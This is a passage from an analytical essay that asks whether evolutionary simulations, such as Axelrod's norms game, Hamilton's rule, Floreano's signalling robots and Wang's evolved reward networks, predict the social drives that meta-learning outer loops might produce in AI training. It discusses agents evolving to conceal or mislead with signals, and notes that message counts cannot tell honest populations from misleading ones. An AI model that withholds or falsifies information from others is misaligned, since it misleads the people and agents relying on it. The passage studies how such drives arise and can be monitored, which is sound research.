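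Changing the condition for donating had an even larger effect. In the original, an agent donates if the difference between tags is less than or equal to its tolerance. Edmonds and Hales changed this to strictly less than, and donation fell to 0.0% at every number of meetings and every cost they tried. Tolerance cannot go below zero, so under the original rule even an agent with zero tolerance has to donate to an exact copy of its tag. Under the strict rule, that agent donates to nobody but still receives donations from more tolerant agents with the same tag. It therefore outscores them and leaves more copies, until no donors remain. Roberts and Sherratt (2002) likewise traced the cooperation to agents being unable to refuse their own kind.

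Tolerance itself was almost irrelevant. With every agent's tolerance fixed at zero and ties broken at random, agents still donated at 75.3% of meetings when each had three meetings per generation. Nearly all donations in the original model went to agents with exactly the same tag. When the program added a very small random error to each tag it copied, the donation rate dropped from 73.7% to 4.0%. Edmonds and Hales concluded that the model shows only that compulsory donation between agents with identical tags can sustain cooperation if groups of identical agents can copy themselves exactly.

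Metta AI's kinship schemes have a similar limitation, because their designers wrote in the rule that relatives share reward.

### A norm that collapsed later

Axelrod's norms game (1986) had a different problem. Its main result was correct only for the length of time he ran it. The game has 20 agents, each with a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness between 0 and 1. In each round every agent gets one opportunity to cheat, with a random probability $S$ that any given other agent will see it. It cheats if its boldness is greater than $S$. Cheating earns it 3 points and takes 1 from every other agent. A witness punishes the cheat with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. When it does, the witness loses 2 points and the cheat loses 9. Four rounds make a generation, after which high scorers leave two copies, low scorers leave none and the rest leave one.

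Punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, so agents who leave it to others tend to do better. Vengefulness falls, boldness rises and the norm against cheating collapses. Axelrod therefore added a metanorm, under which agents also punish anyone who saw cheating and did nothing, which again lowers the punisher's payoff by 2 and the target's by 9. He ran this version five times for 100 generations, and the norm held every time. He concluded that metanorms can prevent cheating if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

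*Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) reports 1,000 runs of Axelrod's model of how a norm evolves, each lasting up to a million generations. The norm was in place in nearly every run after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed later, whatever the starting conditions.

A short calculation shows how fragile the norm is. Suppose every agent always punishes. An agent with boldness $b$ cheats whenever $S < b$, which earns it $3b$ per round on average. The 19 possible witnesses take $19 \times 9 \times b^2/2$ from it. Each of the other agents loses $b$ to the cheating and another $2 \times b^2/2$ to the cost of punishing. Selection depends on how the agent does compared with the others, and the part of that difference which depends on its boldness is

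$$\Delta(b) = 4b - \frac{169}{2}\,b^2.$$

This is largest at $b = 4/169$ (about 0.024), the stable level that Galan and Izquierdo report. At this level, agents cheat only when each witness has less than a 2.4% chance of seeing them.

A witness to such a rare offence can give up 2 points to punish it. If the witness does nothing, each of the other 18 agents has probability $S$ of noticing and taking 9 points from it, for an expected loss of $162S$ points. Punishing therefore loses fewer points only if $S$ is above about 1.2%. If boldness falls slightly below its stable level, most offences are so hard to see that witnesses do better by ignoring them. Vengefulness then falls, which makes ignoring offences even safer, and boldness rises until the norm disappears.

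The program also allows boldness only in steps of one seventh, so a population cannot settle at 0.024. It can settle at zero, where nobody cheats and every agent gets the same score. Vengefulness then has no effect on which agents reproduce, so it drifts at random. By the time a mutation produces a bold agent, there may be too few vengeful agents left to stop it.

Other changes confirm that this drift matters. Galan and Izquierdo cut the mutation rate from 0.01 to 0.001, which gave the population longer to drift between mutations, and the norm collapsed much sooner. It also collapsed sooner when they used a noisier selection rule that picked two agents at random and copied the higher scorer. *Axelrod's metanorms models* notes that without mutation, any population of identical agents would stay the same forever, so the starting population would affect the long-run outcome.

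The payoffs also mattered. Galan and Izquierdo divided both metanorm payoffs by ten, reasoning that people may complain about a latecomer but seldom complain about colleagues who let the lateness pass. The norm collapsed quickly. When the reward for cheating was raised from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs, although a modeller would probably have predicted that this change would weaken it. With more to gain, agents cheat in riskier conditions, so more of them see one another's failures to punish, and vengefulness stays high.

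The million-generation result may not be the right one to apply to AI training. Galan and Izquierdo note that in many social models it is hard to say how much real time a step represents. But when an outer loop copies and mutates candidates, one round of selection in the model corresponds to one round of selection in the search. If engineers stop after 100 rounds, Axelrod's short runs may be the better guide to their system. His mistake would matter only for a search that ran much longer, or one with a lower mutation rate or noisier selection.

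### Fear and attraction in simulated prey

None of the agents in these models learns or has a reward function. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, which they revised in 2026, simulated agents with both. Their prey eat food items scattered over a square arena, and their predators eat the prey. An agent's reward at each step is

$$r = w_{\text{eat}}\,n + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,f + 0.1\,w_{\text{prey}}\,s_{\text{prey}} + 0.1\,w_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{pred}}.$$

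Here $n$ is the number of items eaten and $f$ is the force of the agent's movement as a fraction of the maximum. The two $s$ terms measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 when none is in range to 1 on contact. If $w_{\text{pred}}$ is −20, a predator reading of 0.5 lowers the agent's reward by one point at every step. Kanagawa and Doya treat a negative weight on predators as fear, so fear in this sense is a drive and not only a behaviour.

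Offspring inherit the four weights with small random changes, but not what their parents learned. Each newborn starts with a random neural network and learns by reinforcement. Agents gain energy by eating and lose it by living and moving. Their energy, rather than a preset score for ranking candidates, affects how likely they are to reproduce or die. The initial weights are all close to zero. Each run lasted 10.24 million steps, enough for almost 500 generations of prey and about 50 of predators, and took about 40 hours on a machine with a data-centre graphics chip.

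Kanagawa and Doya ran the default settings with five seeds. In three runs, most prey ended up with a negative weight on predators. In the other two runs, seeds 2 and 4, most had a positive weight, so they received reward for seeing predators. The prey in those two runs also evolved a strongly positive weight on other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups had made individual escape less necessary.

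Seed 1 provided some evidence for this. Its prey split into two lineages about halfway through the run. Prey in one lineage mostly had a positive weight on predators and lived in larger groups. Those in the other feared predators, spent more time alone and turned more sharply when a predator was near. Both lineages persisted for millions of steps, and the fearful one became larger only between 8 and 9 million steps. If the run had stopped at 7 million, it would probably have counted as another in which most prey did not fear predators. All the other runs also contained both prey with positive weights and prey with negative ones.

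Fear predominated in three of the five runs, which is weak evidence of how often it would do so in general. A standard 95% confidence interval for the chance that fear predominates runs from about 15% to 95%. There were so few runs because each one takes a lot of computation, which is a disadvantage of making agents more realistic.

Kanagawa and Doya also varied how well the predators could hunt by giving them small, medium or large mouths. When the predators had larger mouths, the prey's weight on predators became more negative and their weight on other prey increased. More dangerous predators produced more fear and more attraction to company. This is the clearest directional result in the experiment, and it would have been hard to guess from the five default runs, where attraction to company was strongest in the runs without fear.

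The effect of food supply was less regular. At the highest of three supply rates, most prey had a positive weight on predators. Fear was more common at the middle rate, and about as common at the lowest. Kanagawa and Doya think cutting the supply further made little difference because the average number of predators also fell, from about 23 to 18, which reduced the pressure to avoid them. Scarcer food did make more prey averse to being near each other, presumably because neighbours compete for the same food.

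These comparisons leave out runs in which a population died out. Kanagawa and Doya used five of six runs for predators with large mouths, but only 5 of 13 at the highest food supply. The exclusions could bias the results if fear affects extinction, and there is some sign that it does. In the excluded large-mouth run, the prey population crashed before the predators died out. The prey's average weight on predators dropped suddenly at about the same time as the crash, probably because the predators had eaten many of the less fearful prey. The surviving runs may therefore show which drives are compatible with a stable ecosystem rather than which drives selection usually produces. An AI outer loop would not normally have this filter, since engineers can restart a failed population.

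In another experiment, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls that took 10 units of energy from an agent on contact. This is a serious loss, since prey need between 20 and 30 units to reproduce. They reported five of seven runs, and in all five the weight on seeing pitfalls still became positive. Food tended to cluster around the pitfalls, and an agent that foraged well could survive several collisions, but many agents died near them.

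The pitfalls show that danger alone does not guarantee fear, but they don't show which property of predators produces it. Unlike pitfalls, predators move, kill outright and multiply when prey are plentiful. The clustering of food also gave agents a reason to approach the pitfalls. Testing moving pitfalls, or fixed ones with food spread evenly around them, would help separate these explanations.

### What a prediction of fear could have meant

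A prediction, made before the experiment, that the prey would evolve fear would have been right or wrong depending on how it defined fear. If it meant that some prey would have a negative weight on predators, it would have been right in all five runs, but if it meant that most prey would, it would have been right in only three. If it meant that prey would evolve an aversion to whatever harmed them, the results for pitfalls would have refuted it. A prediction about behaviour would need a separate test, because the sensors only face forwards and a prey animal can escape the penalty for seeing a predator by turning its back on it, whether or not it then moves away.

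Averaging across runs can hide the same ambiguity. In an invented example, three runs end with an average weight of −20 and two with +20. The overall average is −4, which looks like mild fear. Someone who used that figure to forecast an outer loop's result would expect a weak drive, although every run produced a strong one.

These examples suggest that before anyone applies a simulation's result to AI, a sensitivity analysis should report the outcome of every seed separately, including failed runs. It should state the criterion, set before the runs began, for what counts as an instance of the drive. It should also show how the outcome changed over time, because early outcomes differed from later ones in both the ethnocentrism model and the norms game. An engineer whose search runs for 100 rounds could then look up the simulation's result after 100 rounds.

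The most useful thing to report about parameters is where the result breaks down. An engineer whose mutation rate is ten times lower than the modeller's learns little from "robust to halving and doubling". Galan and Izquierdo recommend analysing a simplified version of the model mathematically as well. In the norms game, they learned from this analysis why the stable state was so easy to leave, and it led them to test a higher reward for cheating, which they might not have thought of otherwise.

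Structural choices need the most attention because nobody can test all of them. A modeller can at least publish the code and test the rules that the meta-learning outer loop would use. If the outer loop breaks ties at random, the simulation should too. The modeller should also make it possible for agents to do the opposite of what they are reported to evolve to do. Riolo and colleagues' model did not allow this, because its agents could not withhold help from their copies, but Hammond and Axelrod's model does.

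By this standard, the best-supported directional finding is that agents who help only their own group increase relative to agents who help everyone once the groups come into regular contact. This holds across a wide range of parameters and in all 50 runs, as long as agents reproduce locally and can tell groups apart. The finding that more capable predators strengthen fear is more relevant to reward search, because the agents in that simulation learn and selection acts on their reward functions. But it comes from a single simulation with about five runs per condition. Until someone reproduces it independently, it is a reason to test for the same effect in an outer loop, but not to expect it there.

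## Who interacts with whom and who is selected together

Agents with identical bodies, tasks and payoffs can evolve opposite behaviour if they differ in who meets whom and who competes with whom. The second premise is that AI training shares the simulation's pattern of meeting and competing, at least in the respects that produced the result. Biologists have studied these patterns since the 1960s, mainly to explain why animals help each other. Their central result is short enough to apply by hand to the outer loop of meta-learning.

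### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours a behaviour that costs the actor something and benefits somebody else. The behaviour spreads if

$$rb - c > 0,$$

where $c$ is the cost to the actor's fitness, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient's fitness, and $r$ is their relatedness.

Suppose an agent can give up 2 points so that its partner gains 5. If the partner is unrelated, $r$ is 0 and the helper only loses. If $r = 0.5$, the left-hand side is $0.5 \times 5 - 2 = 0.5$, so the tendency to help spreads. Each helper still loses 2 points, but its partner often carries the same parameters for helping, and the partner's 5 extra points make those parameters more likely to be copied. In this example, helping spreads whenever $r$ is above 0.4.

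Relatedness is always relative to the competition. Let $p$ be the probability that an agent's partner shares one of its inherited parameters, and $q$ the same probability for a random member of the pool it competes with. Then

$$r = \frac{p - q}{1 - q}.$$

If $p$ is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.2, relatedness, $r$, is 0.5. If a search has copied its winners so often that any two agents share the parameter with probability 0.9, and it matches partners at random, then $p$ and $q$ are both 0.9 and $r$ is 0. The agents are nearly identical, yet selection does not favour helping, because a partner is no more likely than a rival to carry the helping parameters. A new variant that accepts help and gives none would spread. In AI training, it would be easy to mistake this similarity for relatedness, because a population descended from one good candidate looks like a close family.

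Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule on simulated robots. Groups of eight robots pushed food items to a wall. One output of a robot's neural network determined whether it kept the reward for an item or gave it up so that the other seven could share a reward. The experimenters chose the size of both rewards, so they knew $b$ and $c$. They controlled relatedness ($r$) by cloning. For example, a group of seven clones and one outsider has a relatedness of about 0.75. They bred 20 separate populations for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations of five values of $r$ and five ratios of $c$ to $b$.

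Sharing became common whenever $r$ was greater than $c/b$ and almost disappeared whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, the average level of sharing stayed close to its starting value of one half, but separate populations drifted far apart, as expected if selection favours neither behaviour. Textbook derivations of the rule usually assume that mutations have small effects. The rule held among these robots even though over 40% of the moderate mutations that Waibel and colleagues tested changed performance by more than a quarter.

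However, the design made the rule easy to apply. A shared item gave the recipients the same benefit no matter how many other robots were sharing, so one number could describe $b$. In many tasks, the benefit depends on what the others do. For example, once one agent has cleaned a river, a second cleaner may add little. The robots also helped only their own group but competed with all 1,600 robots in the population, so most of a robot's rivals were robots it did not help.

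### When relatives are also competitors

In nature those two sets often overlap. Offspring tend to stay near their birthplace, so helping neighbours often means helping relatives, as on Hammond and Axelrod's grid. But neighbours also compete for the same space and food. Taylor (1992) calculated how these two effects balance in *Altruism in viscous populations*. In a "viscous" population, individuals move away from their birthplace slowly.

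In his model, each patch has room for $N$ breeding females. An altruist gives up $c$ offspring so that the females on her patch, including herself, have $b$ more offspring in total. The mothers then die. Each daughter stays on her patch with probability $s$ and otherwise moves to a distant one, and all the daughters now on a patch compete for its $N$ places. In the simplest version, offspring are exact copies of their mothers.

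Let $R$ be the altruist's relatedness to a random offspring born on her patch. Her act removes $c$ offspring of relatedness 1 and adds $b$ of average relatedness $R$. A fraction $s$ of the $b - c$ extra offspring stay, and each of them takes a place from somebody else. The loser is a native of the patch with probability $s$, and natives have relatedness $R$ to the altruist. The net effect on her genes is

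$$W = -c + bR - s^2(b - c)R.$$

$R$ itself depends on $N$ and $s$. Two offspring from the same patch have the same mother with probability $1/N$. If they don't, their mothers were both natives with probability $s^2$ and then have relatedness $R$. So

$$R = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,s^2 R.$$

When Taylor put this into the condition $W > 0$, both $R$ and $s$ dropped out and left

$$\frac{b}{N} > c.$$

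The left-hand side is the share of the benefit that comes back to the altruist. The act therefore spreads only if she gains from it herself, as it would if her neighbours were unrelated to her.

With four females to a patch and a 90% chance of staying, $R$ is about 0.64. For an act with $c = 1$ and $b = 3$, Hamilton's rule without the competition term gives $bR - c \approx 0.91$, so altruism should spread. Subtracting the competition term, about 1.03, leaves −0.12. If the chance of staying falls to 50%, relatives are less common on the patch but also compete less, and the total is −0.23. The total is negative whatever the chance of staying.

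*Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (Queller, 1994) showed that Hamilton's rule still gives the right answer if relatedness is measured against the local competitors. In the formula for $r$ above, this means computing $q$ from the agents that compete for the same places. In an outer loop, which agents compete depends on how the program replaces its losers. Suppose it runs matches of five agents and, after each match, overwrites the lowest scorer with a copy of the winner. Partners and competitors are then the same agents, so filling a match with relatives does not select for helping. If the program instead pools the scores from all matches and replaces the worst agents overall, which might be a one-line change in the code, $p$ can be well above $q$ and helping can spread.

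Whitlock (2011) argues that local competition cancels the effects of cooperation completely, as in Taylor's model, only under restrictive conditions. True altruism can evolve when a population's effective size is smaller than the number of individuals in it, as happens when a few individuals leave most of the offspring. Many outer loops copy only their best candidates, so they probably fall outside Taylor's assumptions. Hammond and Axelrod's grid also falls outside them, because generations overlap and cells can be empty, and this may be why helping neighbours survived there.

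It also matters whether individuals help each other before or after they disperse. Taylor considered offspring that help each other just before dispersing. If four mothers have ten offspring each, an act that takes 1 unit from the actor and gives the 40 offspring 5 units in total can spread, even though the actor's own share is only 0.125. Helping can spread here because many of the recipients leave before they compete. An outer loop that lets agents play in groups and then ranks the whole population together follows the same order, with complete mixing between the game and the competition.

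### Honest and misleading lights

The robots that Floreano and colleagues bred also foraged in groups and competed across the whole population. Groups of ten searched a three-metre-square arena that contained food and poison. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only when it drove onto the paper underneath. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was on the food and lost one if it was on the poison. Each robot could switch on a blue light that the others could see. A blue light beside the food could guide the rest of the group to it, but the robot that signalled risked losing its place, because only eight robots fitted around the food and they sometimes pushed each other away.

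In the experiment, the ten robots in each colony were either clones or unrelated. The program chose parents either from the best 20% of the 1,000 robots or from all the robots in the best 20% of the 100 colonies, including poor foragers. Floreano and colleagues evolved 20 separate populations over 500 generations for each of the four combinations.

Working lights improved foraging in three of the four combinations of relatedness and selection method. According to *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009), a doctoral thesis that recounts the experiment, clones foraged 14% to 17% better with lights, whether the program selected parents individually or by colony. Unrelated robots foraged 7.1% better with lights when selected by colony, but 4.7% worse when selected individually. In all 20 populations of unrelated, individually selected robots, the robots tended to shine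 their lights away from the food.

Relatedness matters here because a clone that attracts a colony-mate and loses its place loses it to a robot with the same genome. An unrelated robot doesn't get this benefit, but it gains when its colony does well if whole colonies are selected to supply the parents. Either condition alone was enough to produce useful signals, though weaker ones than when both applied. Among populations that signalled beside the poison, clones selected by colony lit up 82.3% of the time when they detected it, compared with 18.3% for clones selected individually and 24.0% for unrelated robots selected by colony.

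The same population structure produced different honest codes. When colonies of clones were selected as a whole, robots evolved to signal beside the food in 12 populations and beside the poison in 8. Robots scored about 260 on average in the food-signalling populations and about 197 in the poison-signalling ones. None of the 8 poison-signalling populations switched to the better code in the last 200 generations, because a robot that changed its signal before its colony-mates changed their response would send them the wrong way. A forecaster who knew the population structure could have predicted that the signals would be useful, but not what they would mean or how well they would work.

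### Hiding the food

In 17 of the 20 populations of unrelated, individually selected robots, the robots still moved towards blue light at the end, even though the lights were misleading and the robots should have evolved to ignore them. Floreano and colleagues suggested that this response was left over from the early generations, when robots flashed at random. Robots gathered at the food, so most of the light was there, and approaching light helped robots find it.

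Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tracked how much information the robots' blue light gave about the food. This information peaked at generation 16 and then fell steeply until generation 46, as robots stopped lighting up where they fed. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never used their light beside the food, but 11.2% used it there more than half the time. Concealment remained incomplete because robots responded less to the light as it became less informative. A robot that lit up beside the food then lost less, so selection for concealment weakened.

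"Deception" overstates part of what evolved, since many of the robots had only stopped emitting light at the food. Mitri uses "deceptive" for signals that leave the receiver worse off than if it had not perceived them, and does not apply the word to these robots. The 4.7% loss in foraging is consistent with that definition but doesn't prove that the signals meet it, because the figure compares populations that evolved separately. A more direct test would be to switch off the blue vision of robots that had already evolved and check whether they found food faster. For AI training, the safer prediction from this experiment is that unrelated agents with individual scores will withhold useful information. It is less certain that they would also give false information.

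Mitri, Floreano and Keller, in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, filled in the range between strangers and clones. They bred groups of eight at relatedness 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 and 1, always chose parents individually, and evolved 30 populations at each level. They also measured reliability from the receiver's side. A robot's camera image has four quadrants, which they ranked from most to least blue. If the food lies in the quadrant of rank $i$ for a fraction $w_i$ of the time, the reliability of the signal is

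$$\frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i \ln w_i, \qquad H_{\max} = \ln 4.$$

If the food is equally likely to be in any quadrant, the light provides no information and reliability is 0. If the food is always in the brightest quadrant, reliability is 1. If the food is in the brightest quadrant 70% of the time and in each other quadrant 10% of the time, reliability is about 0.32.

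Signal reliability rose with relatedness (correlation 0.58), as did foraging success (0.64). When the robots could not see the blue light signals, relatedness made no significant difference to their foraging success, so the signals probably explain the improvement. The gain levelled off at high relatedness, with robots at 0.75 foraging about as well as clones.

How often the robots used their lights was a poor guide to whether their signals were honest. It did not vary significantly with relatedness, and populations that signalled more foraged better among clones but worse among unrelated robots. An engineer who monitors agents in training by counting their messages could therefore see the same count from an honest population and a misleading one. The reliability index avoids this problem and would be easy to compute for software agents, since all their inputs are recorded.

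### Evolving a motive in groups of five

Wang and colleagues varied population structure in much the same way but studied its effect on reward functions instead of inherited behaviour. Their work is early and uses small networks and simple games.

Each game puts five agents on a grid for 1,000 steps and rewards them for collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents keep a separate body of water free of waste, and cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and a patch never regrows once agents have picked all its apples. An agent therefore does best when the others clean in Cleanup or hold back from picking in Harvest. Agents can also tag each other, which takes one point from the tagger and 50 from the target.

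Each of the 50 policies in the population learned from its own points plus the evolved social term,

$$u = v_1 \max(0,\, \mathbf{w}_1 \cdot \mathbf{f} + b_1) + v_2 \max(0,\, \mathbf{w}_2 \cdot \mathbf{f} + b_2).$$

The list $\mathbf{f}$ holds the recent rewards of all five players, with the agent's own first. In the version that worked best, an apple has full weight when a player collects it, and that weight then falls by 2.5% a step, halving after about 27 steps. Evolution adjusted the numbers in $v$, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$. When the program copied a successful policy, the copy also kept everything the policy had learned, unlike the offspring of animals.

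Wang and colleagues compared five combinations of matching and reward network, the small network that computes $u$.

| Matching | Reward network | Score for the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | – | About 0 points for the group in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| Random | One per agent | The agent's own return | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| By cooperativeness | None | – | Same as random matching without a network |
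| By cooperativeness | One per agent | The agent's own return | Very high in both games |
| Random | One shared by all five | The group's total return | About as high |

In Harvest, the group gets a total of 400 if everyone grabs apples as fast as possible. To match agents by cooperativeness, the program ranked them and put agents of similar rank together. In Cleanup, it ranked them by how long they had spent cleaning in the last episode, and in Harvest, by how far their return had fallen below the group's average.

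Hamilton's rule accounts for most of the table. Under random matching, a generous reward network helps agents that are no more likely than average to have a generous network themselves. Matching by cooperativeness puts generous networks together, so $p$ rises above $q$. Without a social term, this matching has no effect because the agents have no inherited generosity to sort. One drawback, according to Wang and colleagues, is that the method needs an honest signal of cooperativeness, which agents in such games normally lack. This is less of an obstacle in training than it would be among animals, because an engineer's matchmaking program can read the logs.

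When policies share one reward network, the reward networks form a separate population. In each episode, the program draws five policies at random and gives them all the same reward network. It ranks the policies by their own returns and the reward networks by the group's returns. The five policies may be otherwise unrelated, but their reward functions are identical, so relatedness for the reward function is 1. Predicting a drive therefore requires computing relatedness for the reward function's parameters, since relatedness between the rest of the networks could give the wrong answer.

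The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from sharing the network and how much from scoring the group, because both changed together. Testing five different reward networks, each scored on the group's total, would separate the two effects. The closest of Floreano's conditions is the one with unrelated robots selected by colony. Those robots evolved useful signals but gained less than clones did. It is reasonable to expect that group scoring without a shared network would also give part of the improvement here.

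The drives that evolved in the two games differed. In Cleanup, one of the two $v$ weights ended up close to zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents needed only a simple motive, a reward when other agents were rewarded. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because the agents also had to discourage each other from taking too much. An invented example shows how this could work. Let $F$ be the group's recent total, and let

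$$u = \max(0, F) - 3\max(0, F - 10).$$

At $F = 8$ the agent gets a bonus of 8, but at $F = 20$ it gets a penalty of 10. An agent with this drive is content when its companions eat moderately but dislikes it when they eat a lot. The same population structure and scoring rule therefore produced a simple liking for others' success in one game and a more conditional drive in the other. Evolution put little pressure on the weights $\mathbf{w}$, which let the agent treat individual companions differently, because the companions changed in every episode.

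In Harvest, agents also tagged each other more often when each had its own reward network than when all five shared one based on recent rewards. This could be an early sign of spite, or just punishment that deters greedy players, and the number of tags doesn't distinguish the two.

All of this assumes that every agent knows exactly what reward the others receive. Wang and colleagues chose this assumption to keep the effect of evolution separate from the quality of the signals, and they suggest adding noise or even deception later. Engineers can satisfy it in training because the game software has all five agents' rewards. After training, an agent among strangers would have to guess how they are doing from what they show it, and they could exaggerate their needs. When the experiment used the agents' predictions of future reward instead of their recent rewards, the results were less stable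 and generally worse, which suggests that the quality of this information matters a good deal.

The statistics are also limited. The error bands around the group returns show variation among agents within a population, and those agents are not independent tests because they copy one another and play together. The robot experiments used 20 or 30 separate populations for each condition. By that standard, the evidence that shared networks produce cooperation is thin, although the gap between conditions is large and in the direction that theory predicts.

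### Contests between groups

Groups in Cleanup and Harvest never meet, so selection on the group's total doesn't favor hostility to outsiders. *The coevolution of parochial altruism and war* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) models groups that fight. Its agents can be altruistic, meaning they give up some of their own payoff to benefit their group, parochial, meaning hostile to other groups, or both. Under conditions that resemble those of late Pleistocene and early Holocene humans, neither trait could survive by itself, but the two could survive together because parochial agents provoked conflicts and groups with many parochial altruists tended to win them.

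The simulation in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007) starts with 20 groups of 26 agents, all tolerant and selfish. When two groups meet, they interact peacefully with a probability equal to the product of their shares of tolerant members. If 40% of one group and 90% of the other are tolerant, the meeting is hostile with probability $1 - 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.64$. A hostile meeting turns into war with a probability equal to the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists. If those shares are 50% and 10%, the probability of war is 0.4. If war breaks out, the group with more parochial altruists wins with probability $0.5 + 0.4/2 = 0.7$, and otherwise the war is a draw. Parochial altruists on both sides risk death.

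Under these rules, the weaker side never wins and evenly matched groups never fight, which keeps the gains from militancy high and limits the losses. Assumptions about how often groups fight and what happens afterwards can also raise relatedness within groups without the modeller setting it. Kay, Keller and Lehmann (2021) argue more generally, in *Reply to Leimar and Hammerstein*, that limited gene flow between groups makes their members related. If so, Hamilton's rule may be enough to explain part of the altruism in a model of group conflict. A fighter may also gain personally when its group wins, which makes its sacrifice smaller than it looks.

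There is a separate dispute about history. Researchers who studied 148 lethal episodes in 21 mobile foraging societies found that most were homicides rather than warfare, and they took this to contradict Bowles. Bowles (2013), in *Lethal Aggression*, replied that he had never claimed war was pervasive. He had used data on deaths in conflicts between groups to set the parameters of a model. The dispute matters for human origins but hardly at all for AI, because the engineers who run an outer loop decide how often its groups fight.

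### Five structures in AI training

Engineers can also measure relatedness in their own system by recording which reward functions appeared in the same game, which ones the program ranked against each other, and how similar their parameters were. The table lists five common or feasible arrangements. Unless otherwise noted, agents play games in which cooperation can make everyone better off, and the program ranks candidates across the whole population.

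| Arrangement | Relatedness of partners' reward functions | Drive that selection should favour | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent trained alone | No partners | No social drive | High |
| Self-play among copies | 1 | Concern for partners, honest signals | Moderate |
| Separate policies and reward functions, random matching, individual scores | About 0 | Indifference to partners, perhaps a drive to conceal or mislead | Moderate for indifference, low for the rest |
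| One reward function shared by a group, group score | 1 | Reward for the success of other members | Moderate, from direct but early evidence |
| Tournaments between teams with shared reward functions | 1 within a team, about 0 between teams | Loyalty to the team, hostility to rivals | Low |

The first prediction is about what selection favors, so an agent may still end up with a social drive by accident. If the search space includes a weight on other agents but training includes no other agents, the weight never affects the score and can drift to any value. An agent with a weight of −5 would behave the same as one with a weight of +5 until it met another agent.

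Agents that play only against their own copies have the same relatedness as Floreano's clones, so it is reasonable to expect honest signals. But a drive to help copies and a drive to help everyone produce the same behaviour when agents meet only copies, so selection can't distinguish them. Favouritism should require contact with other lineages and an input that identifies them, as it did on Hammond and Axelrod's grid. In a zero-sum game, self-play provides no basis for choosing a reward function, because one copy's gain is the other's loss and every candidate averages zero. Engineers would have to score the candidates against outside opponents, which changes who interacts with whom.

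For separate policies in one population, the evidence against altruism comes from both robots and reward networks and is consistent with theory. The evidence for misleading signals comes only from robots that inherited their signals directly. Matching agents by skill could change the prediction. Engineers sometimes do this to keep games close, and because recent copies of one parent usually have similar skill, it could accidentally raise $p$ above $q$ and favour more cooperation than random matching would.

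A shared reward function is the only arrangement in the table for which an experiment has evolved the predicted drive itself. But the two games produced different weights, so a forecaster could predict that the reward would depend on other members' success but would need to know the game to predict how.

Team tournaments have the weakest support because no agent in Choi and Bowles's model learns and the model's result depends on specific rules about war. Unlike the model, a tournament also has an objective that counts a rival's loss as a gain. Agents might then learn to harm rivals because it wins matches, whether or not their reward functions contain any hostility. In a small tournament, opponents can also be less similar than two agents drawn at random. This makes relatedness negative, which is relevant to whether spite evolves.

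## Biological fitness and engineered objectives

Floreano's robots evolved under a foraging score that an engineer could have written. Hammond and Axelrod's agents had no such score and reproduced when chance, help from neighbours and an empty adjacent cell allowed it. Researchers use the word "fitness" in both cases, so the third premise, that the scoring in the simulation matches the outer-loop objective, can hold for one simulation and fail for another.

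In nature, fitness is relative. An animal with four surviving young is doing badly if its neighbours have six. Nobody sets the criterion, because fitness only summarises who survived and reproduced. The traits that raise it change as the rest of the population changes. An outer-loop objective, by contrast, is a piece of code that stays the same until an engineer edits it, and it can measure something absolute, such as the number of items an agent eats.

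### Fitness that nobody wrote down

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, tried to give learning agents something close to natural fitness. Their simplest world starts with five agents on a grid, each with a different genome. An agent has to eat one unit of food per step to stay alive, and it produces an exact copy of itself once it is mature and has stored enough. It can also attack a neighbour. Repeated attacks kill the victim, and the attacker takes half of the food the victim had collected. The reward of agent $i$ at each step is

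$$r^i = \sum_{j \text{ alive}} k(g^i, g^j),$$

where $k$ is the share of genes that agents $i$ and $j$ have in common. Since offspring are exact copies, $k$ is 1 within a family and 0 between families, so the reward is simply the size of the agent's family. An agent that dies gets a final reward for the relatives who outlive it, with less weight on the distant future.

At first the agents met only strangers, and they learned to attack everyone. As they got better at finding food, they began to reproduce, so more of the agents they met were relatives, and violence within families peaked. Kinship was one of the things agents could see about a neighbour, and they later learned to use it, sparing relatives but still attacking strangers. Eventually, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed the family's food to members that could still breed.

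The agents got no reward for a stranger's death, though this behavior looks like evolved hostility to outsiders. Attacks increased their reward because they brought food, which made the family larger. Rewarding an absolute count can therefore produce conflict if the resources that raise the count are scarce. As in Metta AI's kinship schemes, the designers wrote the reward themselves. Abrantes and colleagues call it "given by God" and keep it fixed.

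One reason they give for fixing it is that the best reward function keeps changing when every agent is learning. Singh and colleagues' formula assumes a fixed distribution of environments, but the other agents are part of each agent's environment, and their behaviour changes as they learn. Writing the objective as a fixed line of code, such as "share of games won against the current population", doesn't solve this. Agents with a given reward function may win 70% of games this month but only 40% next month against better opponents.

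For comparison, Abrantes and colleagues ran a standard evolutionary algorithm, which needs an explicitly defined score. They first used family size summed over time, then switched to family size measured after 500 steps once the agents could survive. Engineers can easily change an objective partway through a search in this way. The families that evolved under these scores learned to sweep across the world in a diagonal line, which gave food time to regrow fully before they returned. This works well for a family that has the world to itself. But when the two best of these families shared a world with the two best from the other method, the families that swept consistently died out. A good score in one population therefore did not guarantee success in another. The two methods also learned in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring.

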